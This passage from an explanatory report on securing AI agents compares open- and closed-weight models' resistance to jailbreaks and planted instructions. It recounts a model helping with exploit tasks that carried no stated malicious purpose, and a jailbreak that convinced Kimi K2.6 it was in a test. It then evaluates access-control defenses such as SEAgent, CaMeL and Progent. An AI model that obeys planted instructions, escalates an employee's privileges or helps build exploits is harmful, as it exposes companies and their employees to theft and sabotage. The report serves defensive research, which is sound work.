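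The evaluators then used an automated system that kept searching for stronger attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. Because this test covered one malicious task and one delivery method, with five runs for each model, CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Resistance to public attacks is useful at the help desk, where many attackers would try those first, but it doesn't rule out new attacks that someone finds offline.

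The evaluators also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with hacking. It refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests, even when the evaluators added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks over up to 300 messages.

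CAISI attributes this contrast to how the requests were framed. Defenders also develop exploits to test their own systems, so many hacking tasks have legitimate uses. The evaluators therefore gave the 30 chat requests an openly malicious purpose, while the ExploitBench tasks had no such framing. The results suggest that GLM-5.2 responds more to stated bad intentions than to the danger of the work. Refusals based on stated intent are poorly suited to the help desk, where a dishonest employee has reason to make his request sound routine.

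Tool use, as well as framing, may be part of the explanation. The 30 requests were single messages, while the ten exploit tasks involved tools, and tools reduced refusals in Rodríguez and colleagues' tests. To separate the effects of framing and tool use, evaluators would have to give GLM-5.2 openly malicious tasks with tools and neutral versions without them.

UK AISI and CAISI found something similar with Kimi K3, whose safeguards allowed exploit development as well as the simulated network attack. The model was limited by its skill, and never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so these tests don't show whether Kimi K3 is more compliant than the versions of closed models that customers can use.

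### DTap's comparison of open and closed models

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-weight models are more susceptible to misuse by their own users. They tested agents with 3,876 attacks in 14 kinds of work and checked the state of the simulated services to see whether each attack had caused harm. The table gives their overall results.

| Model | Weights | Harness | Attacks by the user | Planted attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
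|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | Agents SDK | 46.5% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | Agents SDK | 58.8% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | Agents SDK | 51.0% | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | OpenClaw | 59.6% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | OpenClaw | 38.6% | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | OpenClaw | 28.9% | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Claude Code | 26.9% | 25.2% | 80.8% |
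| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | Google ADK | 47.9% | 55.7% | 87.0% |

Only two of the models have open weights, and only one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, supports the conclusion. In OpenClaw, attacks by users succeeded far more often against DeepSeek than against GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.2 was almost as vulnerable as DeepSeek when it ran in the Agents SDK, where 58.8% of attacks succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had the worst result for planted attacks.

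The other open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had lower attack success rates than both closed models in the same harness, partly because it was less able to complete tasks at all. It completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks. When working with files, it completed 61.7% of ordinary tasks, and users' attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time and planted attacks 32.8%. Users' attacks on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 still succeeded more often in file work, about 84% of the time.

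The researchers' choice of attacks may also have distorted the comparison. They kept attacks that had worked on GPT-5.1 and reused them unchanged on the other models. Such attacks might transfer best to GPT-5.1's close relatives, which would make DeepSeek look safer than it is. A real attacker would tune attacks to the target model, and open weights would make that easier.

The two DeepSeek models were also among the most compliant in both harnesses in the LITMUS results. Much of the evidence that open-weight models are weaker therefore comes from one developer's models. GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks is a reason not to assume that every open-weight model is weaker.

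### Training or missing classifiers

When an open-weight model does worse than a closed one, its developer may have trained it less thoroughly to resist attacks, or it may lack the classifiers that a provider runs. The evaluators of GLM-5.2 ran the closed models as the public gets them, with their providers' system-level safeguards on, and ran the open-weight models on their own servers without adding safeguards. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing between the two as they come, but it doesn't show which model was better trained to resist attacks.

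To separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the models, evaluators would have to test the closed models with their safeguards off, or put the same classifier in front of every model. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards for its capability tests but left them on for its hijacking and refusal tests.

The classifiers probably matter more in some tests than in others. A provider's classifier for hacking could easily explain a difference in how often models help with exploits. It seems less likely to flag an email containing instructions for an agent to forward a document, so differences in hijacking rates may be due more to training. This is only a guess, since a provider could also run a detector for planted instructions.

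The help desk could add a missing classifier but couldn't easily redo the developer's safety training. Adding a classifier may not be enough, though. In Hahm and colleagues' tests, the screening model WildGuard did little on its own to protect a coding agent built on Llama. The engineers would have to choose a classifier, test it on their own tickets and keep it up to date.

A company using a closed model would still have to do some of this work. The model's provider can recognize a request for malware, but it doesn't know which employee owns an account or who may approve a change to the payroll group. The company has to supply that information whichever model it uses.

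Hosting affects the risk as much as the license does. A company can also pay someone else to host an open-weight model, and that host may add its own filters. CAISI warns that testing a model through such a service could give different results from CAISI's own tests, especially for security and safeguards. If the help desk moved the same model from a hosted service to its own servers, it could lose a filter.

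### The dispute over openness

People who worry about releasing weights point out that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

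Oversight is also harder with open-weight models. Anthropic could ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, because Claude runs on a system Anthropic controls. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how it is used on other people's computers or recall copies they have already downloaded.

Cappos's claim holds for attackers who control the model, but it is too strong for those who can only send it messages. The help-desk agent's refusals can still stop some attacks, though a determined attacker may soon get past them. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Kimi K2.6 by interfering with its system instructions and convincing it that it was in a test environment. Mindgard said it told the model's developer, Moonshot AI, and got no reply.

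In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged that open-weight models carry real risks but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that open models let more people find and repair vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

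Earlier research partly supports the companies' argument. Arditi and colleagues could locate the refusal direction, and Hahm and colleagues could read signs of harmful requests in an agent's activations, because they had the weights. The help desk's engineers could build a monitor from such signals, which they couldn't do with a model they could reach only through a provider's service. But an attacker can use the same access to look for inputs that avoid the monitor, so the research doesn't settle whether openness favors defenders overall.

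The best practical case for openness comes from Hugging Face's response to the July attack. Its staff needed a model to help analyze more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff first tried closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure and, by their account, finished in hours what would usually take days.

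Running the model privately also kept the attackers' data and the company's credentials in-house. SC Media quotes Hugging Face's advice to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but SANS Internet Storm Center, which urges readers to be skeptical of OpenAI's account of the attack, similarly recommends testing any commercial model on real malicious material in advance and keeping a local one as an alternative.

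A provider could solve part of the problem by approving incident responders in advance, but the responders would still have to send sensitive data to an outside company. Closed weights also didn't prevent the attack itself, although OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for the test.

GLM-5.2 would work with attack material when nobody stated a malicious purpose. CAISI treated much the same behavior as a weakness, but it helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in the company had suffered, and it could equally help someone plan one. A model given only the request can't reliably distinguish the two uses, whether or not its weights are public.

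## How access limits contain a jailbroken agent

Better models, prompts and classifiers make an agent less likely to comply with an attacker, but the help desk's model may still comply, so its engineers also have to decide what happens when it produces a forbidden call. Software outside the model can block that call even when a jailbreak has succeeded.

A reference monitor is software that checks access requests against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1970s and lists three requirements. The monitor must check every access, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. A monitor at the help desk would fail the first requirement if the agent could reach the directory without going through it.

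### Limits outside the model

The most direct limit is to have the directory check whether the employee who made the request is allowed to change the group. It currently checks the service account's permissions instead.

Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what a hijacked agent can do and for how long. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* recommends withdrawing or reducing permissions when a task ends. For example, the harness could obtain a credential that allows only a password reset for one named employee and expires after five minutes. An attacker could still misuse it in those five minutes, but only on that account.

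Isolation and network limits restrict what the agent's process can reach. The help desk's server needs to contact the ticket system, the wiki and the directory, so the company can block all other connections. But an allowed connection can carry more than the engineers intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes agents that used access meant for downloading software packages to make arbitrary internet requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, planted text can get it to send sensitive data in a plausible email. A network rule can't distinguish that email from an ordinary one.

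A person can also approve certain actions before they happen. Matsuoka recommends an independent policy decision, and human confirmation where appropriate, before an agent accesses credentials, sends outside messages, runs code, makes purchases, exports data or does anything irreversible. The approver should see the actual call and its arguments, since a hijacked model's description of it could be misleading. People would also learn to click "approve" without reading if they got too many requests.

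### How SEAgent decides

SEAgent, the access-control system that Ji and colleagues built, puts a check between an agent and its tools. Before the agent runs, developers label its parts. A tool gets five labels:

- what it acts on (local, external or physical)
- what it does (read, write or execute)
- how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high)
- whether its output may contain personal information
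- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered

Agents and document databases also get a trust label, and databases get a privacy label.

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves. An employee's request adds an arrow from the employee to the agent. A call to the ticket tool adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and the result adds an arrow back to the agent. Each call has its own node, which records the call's arguments.

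Before each call runs, SEAgent checks the graph against written policies. Each policy specifies a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along it, and a decision to allow, deny or ask. One of the four policies that Ji and colleagues tested covers information from an external tool with unfiltered output. If that information leads to a call that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity, SEAgent denies the call.

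The most specific matching policy applies. If it requires asking the user, the user sees the path and a short explanation, then blocks the call, allows it once, or always allows that pattern. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each request. A separate memory stores earlier messages with their origins and restores a message's place in the graph when retrieving it. Text planted during one request therefore can't pass as trusted in the next.

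Under these policies, the engineers would probably label the help desk's ticket tool external and unfiltered, because it returns text from strangers. A password reset is a sensitive write, so SEAgent would then deny every reset after the agent read a ticket. If the engineers labeled tickets as trusted to get the agent working again, a stranger's email could trigger a reset. They would need a finer distinction, perhaps with separate tools for employees' tickets and outside email.

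### What the 0% result covers

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate to 0% on both benchmarks that Ji and colleagues used. On AgentDojo, attacks through tool results succeeded 39.14% of the time against the undefended agent. On InjecAgent, SEAgent also stopped every attack through retrieved documents.

One policy looks closely fitted to InjecAgent, whose data-theft attacks send the stolen data by email. It denies calls to the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The policy is sensible, but an attacker who sent the data with a different tool would not trigger it.

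The result also doesn't cover every type of attack that SEAgent is meant to stop. For attacks between agents, Ji and colleagues describe one example, in which SEAgent stops a search agent from having the front door unlocked. They ran no experiments on attacks by a dishonest user, arguing that SEAgent keeps each user's history separate. That protects employees from each other's text but doesn't stop an employee from asking for something he isn't entitled to. SEAgent's policies can refer to agents, tools and databases but not to users, so the engineers couldn't write a rule that only a group's owner may change it.

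A system that blocked every sensitive action would also have an ASR of 0%, so the result means little without a measure of useful work. Ji and colleagues measured useful work on other benchmarks, including API-Bank, which they rewrote so that each task was a single request. In the table of API-Bank results, "Correct" is the share of tool calls and arguments that matched the expected ones, and a false positive is an ordinary task flagged as an attack.

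| Tools needed | Correct: no defense | Correct: IsolateGPT | Correct: SEAgent | False positives: IsolateGPT | False positives: SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAgent did about as well as the undefended agent overall. Both of its false positives occurred when the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say a real deployment could avoid this by labeling Wikipedia as trusted. That seems unwise because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

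The test above left out SEAgent's memory. Another test turned it on and used a version of API-Bank that kept the original conversations. Average correctness was 68.29%, against 72.97% for the undefended agent, a loss Ji and colleagues call modest. On two-tool tasks, however, the loss was much larger, with correctness at 50.00% against 74.39%. In a test with several agents, SEAgent completed slightly more tasks than an undefended system and used about a third fewer tokens. The researchers had turned off labels and policies for that test, so the result reflects the memory more than the access control.

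IsolateGPT lost much more performance. It uses a central planner, the hub, to assign work to separate compartments for tools, called spokes. On two-tool tasks it was 42 points less accurate than the undefended agent and took about three times as long. *IsolateGPT* (2024) claims protection "without loss of functionality", but Ji and colleagues note that earlier tests used a few simple tools and tasks. Isolation stopped nearly all attacks through tool results, reducing the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.82%. It was much weaker against poisoned documents, which succeeded 43 to 55% of the time when the hub read them and 3 to 6% when a spoke did.

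### CaMeL separates planning from reading

*CaMeLoT*, a 2026 extension of Google DeepMind's CaMeL, describes how CaMeL divides work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and turns it into limited, structured values, such as a client's name from an email. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each call, a policy written in Python can use that record to reject the call.

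This prevents a stranger's email from adding a new step to the program. But the program's values can still be wrong, which is how planted text changed whom the owner let into her house. A policy could require the ID to come from a source the owner controls, but someone has to think of that rule and write it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the policies also check only the current call, so it's hard to forbid a harmful sequence of calls.

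The privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers must therefore document the format of every tool's output in advance, which is a modest, one-time job. A harder problem is that the help desk's agent often can't know what a ticket requires before reading it.

AgentDojo mostly avoids this difficulty. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark require this, and each includes outside text with instructions the agent should follow, such as a prompt to log in before paying. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks under these conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all of the ten defenses they tested are either too insecure or too restrictive for real use.

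Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from CaMeL's developers showing that agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defenses on newly generated attack cases. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted instructions, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. A company that needed a working help desk might well prefer PromptArmor if something else protected its most sensitive tools.

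### Progent writes a policy for each task

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against rules on tool names and arguments, without changing the agent's design. A rule might allow the reset tool only for the username "mlee". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, the opposite of SEAgent's default.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A planted instruction could influence those proposals, so a separate program compares the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

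A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. Any other change needs approval. Suppose the policy allows resets for any employee, and the agent then learns that the request concerns mlee. Narrowing the rule to mlee takes effect at once. If planted text leads the model to propose a rule that allows group changes, Progent asks for approval, because the old policy didn't allow them.

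With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary work, even though it automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so review wouldn't take much time on tasks like these.

Those attacks came from a fixed set. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for Progent. It disguised the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorized, so that the model writing the rules would allow it. They used Qwen2.5 7B both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran the study three times.

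| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one, possibly because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tried only one adapted attack on one small model. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and their results had not been peer-reviewed. The results are still useful to a company with an open-weight model because they suggest that Progent can protect a weak agent, although the agent then completes two fifths fewer tasks and makes about 15 times as many model calls per task.

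Progent also assumes that the user is honest. If an employee asks to join the administrators group, the model could write a rule that allows it. The company can prevent this with a permanent policy that task-specific rules can't override. But a permanent ban on group changes would also stop the group's owner, so the company still needs a way to check who is asking.

### Assumptions behind the defenses

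SEAgent assumes that the tools are trustworthy. That is reasonable for four tools that the company wrote, but less so for tools it downloads. The survey of threats to agents describes attacks in which a malicious tool description redirects an agent to the wrong function without exploiting any flaw in the code.

The labels also have to be right. Ji and colleagues had a model and people label the same 80 tools. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.95 overall but 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the model gave a browsing tool low sensitivity, while the people rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing pages. Under the policies Ji and colleagues tested, that mistake would exempt the tool from three of the four checks.

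Even a correct label can become wrong when someone copies text. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives the example of a trusted employee who pastes an attacker's words into a new document. If the system records only the employee as the author, the record omits the attacker's influence. A help-desk technician could do this by pasting part of a stranger's email into the wiki.

Progent and CaMeL depend on a person or model specifying which actions a task needs, but these are often unknown in advance. In Shi and colleagues' own running example, a user tells an agent to do whatever a coworker's email lists. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem for such defenses, because untrusted text has to influence what the agent does. Asking the user to approve each action doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can also mislead the user.

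Finally, SEAgent assumes that agents don't exceed their task unprompted, though some do. If an employee types a request about her own account and the agent mistakenly resets someone else's password, no untrusted source appears in the graph, so SEAgent's tested policies wouldn't match and the call would go ahead. A check on the employee's rights would stop the call regardless of why the agent made it.

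### Why a benchmark can't show zero risk

AgentDojo has 629 attack cases. If a defense stopped all of them, and they were a random sample of the attacks it would face, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. This is because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n when all n attacks fail.

Attackers learn which attacks fail and try others, so their attempts are not random samples. Narisetty and colleagues cite research on twelve defenses that mostly operate on text or inside the model. Almost no attacks had reportedly succeeded against many of them, but when researchers designed attacks for each one, most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. CAISI likewise argues that security evaluations have to keep evolving because attackers adapt to particular targets.

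*The Devil is in the Context* shows that a 0% attack success rate can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. On a selection of existing cases, every system tested had a rate of 0%, including the one without a defense, so this test couldn't have shown that any defense worked. On newly generated cases, rates ranged from 2.5% to 20%. All of the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases, so small differences between defenses mean little.

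A proof can cover every possible attack, but only under its stated assumptions. Progent's proof shows that its rules can't expand without approval, whatever the attacker writes, but it doesn't establish that the initial rules were right or that the approver was careful.

### Redesigning the help desk

Suppose the engineers remove the service account's right to change groups. When an employee asks for a change, the harness obtains a short-lived credential tied to that employee's login, and the directory checks the employee's rights. An employee with no rights over the payroll group can't add himself to it, even if he jailbreaks the model. The group's owner can still ask the agent to add someone.

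This removes the direct path from an ordinary employee to the group, but the agent can remain a confused deputy while it works for the owner. If it reads a stranger's email during her session, the email can use her rights. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose a stricter rule, under which an action needs the permission of everyone who influenced it. If I is the set of people whose text reached the decision, and P(u) is the set of actions that person u may take, the allowed actions are

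⋂_{u ∈ I} P(u)

The agent can do only what everyone who has influenced it is allowed to do, so each additional person can only shrink the set of permitted actions. A stranger has no right to change the payroll group, so once his email has influenced the agent, the directory rejects the agent's attempt to change it, even if the owner asked for the change and nobody recognized the email as an attack.

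The table compares the three ways of checking rights.

| Attempted change to the payroll group | Check the service account | Check the requester | Check everyone who influenced the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks to be added | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Planted text adds a stranger while the agent works for the owner | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| An employee has the owner's password reset and logs in as her | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
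| The owner adds someone who shouldn't have access | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row is the chain that defeated the help desk's earlier approval check. All three systems allow it because the employee has the owner's login, so the directory identifies him as the owner. To break the chain, the engineers also have to change password resets. An employee should be able to reset only his own password, but someone who is locked out can't log in to prove who he is. The reset tool could send a one-time link to the phone number on record, so that the new password never reaches the model or the ticket. The employee could still have a link sent to the owner's phone, but he could no longer log in as her.

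This example also shows why permission has to cover a tool call's arguments. If the policy said only that employees may use the reset tool, everyone who influenced the call would have permission, and the agent could reset anyone's password. Replies need their own rule because Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof covers actions but not messages, so it doesn't rule out the agent putting the password in a reply.

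The strict rule could block a lot of legitimate work. Suppose the owner asks the agent to add a new colleague to the group, and the agent first reads a wiki page that ten employees have edited. Most of those employees aren't allowed to change the group, so the directory rejects her request. The agent could make the change before reading the page, or read the page in a separate run. If the colleague's username is in an email he wrote, the owner may have to start a new session and choose his name from the directory herself. An outsider could also use the rule to disrupt the help desk by getting text he wrote into as many requests as possible.

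Nobody yet knows how much useful work the rule would block. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that it prevents escalation if the record of who influenced each action is complete, every action passes through the check, and several other conditions hold, but they make no claim about how much useful work it allows. Their AgentDojo runs only read data, so the runs provide no evidence about actions that change anything. The help desk could start by applying the strict rule to sensitive groups and checking only the requester for the rest.

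Some harms remain even if every check works. The owner may be dishonest, or someone may persuade her to add the wrong person. A hijacked agent can leak a file to someone who is allowed to read it but shouldn't have it for that purpose, delete work that the employee is allowed to delete, or give him false advice. Two employees can also combine rights that each holds legitimately.

### What training and filters add

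Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that training and text filters can't provide this kind of protection. Suppose the owner and Ben each write a ticket with the same words, "Please add Ben to the payroll group." A model or filter that receives only the text has to treat the tickets alike, so it either refuses the owner or obeys Ben. Only the author's identity distinguishes the two tickets, and that has to come from outside the text.

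If the owner is allowed to add either Ben or Bea, a rights check can't determine which one she meant. The model has to work that out from her request, and training that helps it resist planted text makes it less likely to add the wrong person.

Defenses that make attacks less likely to succeed vary in how well they work. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a set of cases where attacks often worked, security instructions in the prompt reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 58.2% to 14.3%, while classifiers designed for chat left it at about 44%. Such defenses work well alongside access limits. In Shi and colleagues' tests, adding Progent to Meta-SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model trained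 to resist injection, reduced ASR from 4.8% to 0.3%. Training that preserves refusals could help in the same way, but refusals that work 95% of the time shouldn't be the only protection for the administrators group.

### A three-stage test for one deployment

The help desk can find the source of its risk by giving the same requests to the upstream model, the derived model and the full agent. The set should include proper requests, improper ones that sound routine, and openly improper ones, both typed by an employee and planted in tickets. The proper requests show whether a safer result comes only from the agent doing less.

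In the first two stages, the engineers give each model the same instructions and simulated versions of the four tools, so that only the weights differ. In the third, they connect the derived model to the real harness and a copy of the directory. They record every call the model attempts and every change that takes place.

Suppose the upstream model attempts a forbidden call on 10 of 200 improper requests, the derived model on 40 and the full agent on 60. Fine-tuning accounts for 30 of the 50 additional attempts, and the harness for the other 20. If the directory shows two unauthorized changes, the access checks stopped 58 of the full agent's attempts, and the engineers need to find out how the other two got through.

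The directory has to be the final evidence of whether an attack succeeded, because neither the agent's reply nor a judge's reading of it is reliable enough. Nguyen and colleagues inspected the machine after each run and also had a model judge the transcript. The judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while the inspections found 15.4%. Explicit refusals made up no more than 1% of any model's runs, so counting them would have revealed almost nothing about which attacks failed.

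After running the fixed requests, testers should try to break the system. They can search for jailbreaks on the upstream model, as an outside attacker would, and try the successful ones on the derived model and the full agent. Then they should attack the full agent directly, knowing all its policies. Narisetty and colleagues recommend that testers also try to disguise where text came from and mislead the people who approve actions, and they consider attacks that use only permitted calls the next important experiment.

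The engineers should also test the access checks without the model. A script can log in as an ordinary employee and send every forbidden call straight to the harness, as if a jailbreak had worked perfectly. If the script can change the payroll group, the access checks have a flaw that refusal training would not fix. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's evaluator applies the same idea to a simplified model of a defense, exploring everything an agent could do within a set number of steps.

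These results apply only to the versions tested. Matsuoka recommends recording the exact version of the base model, any fine-tuned additions, the prompts, the harness, the tool descriptions and the policies. The engineers need to repeat the second and third stages if they fine-tune the model on new tickets, and at least the third if they add a tool or change a permission.
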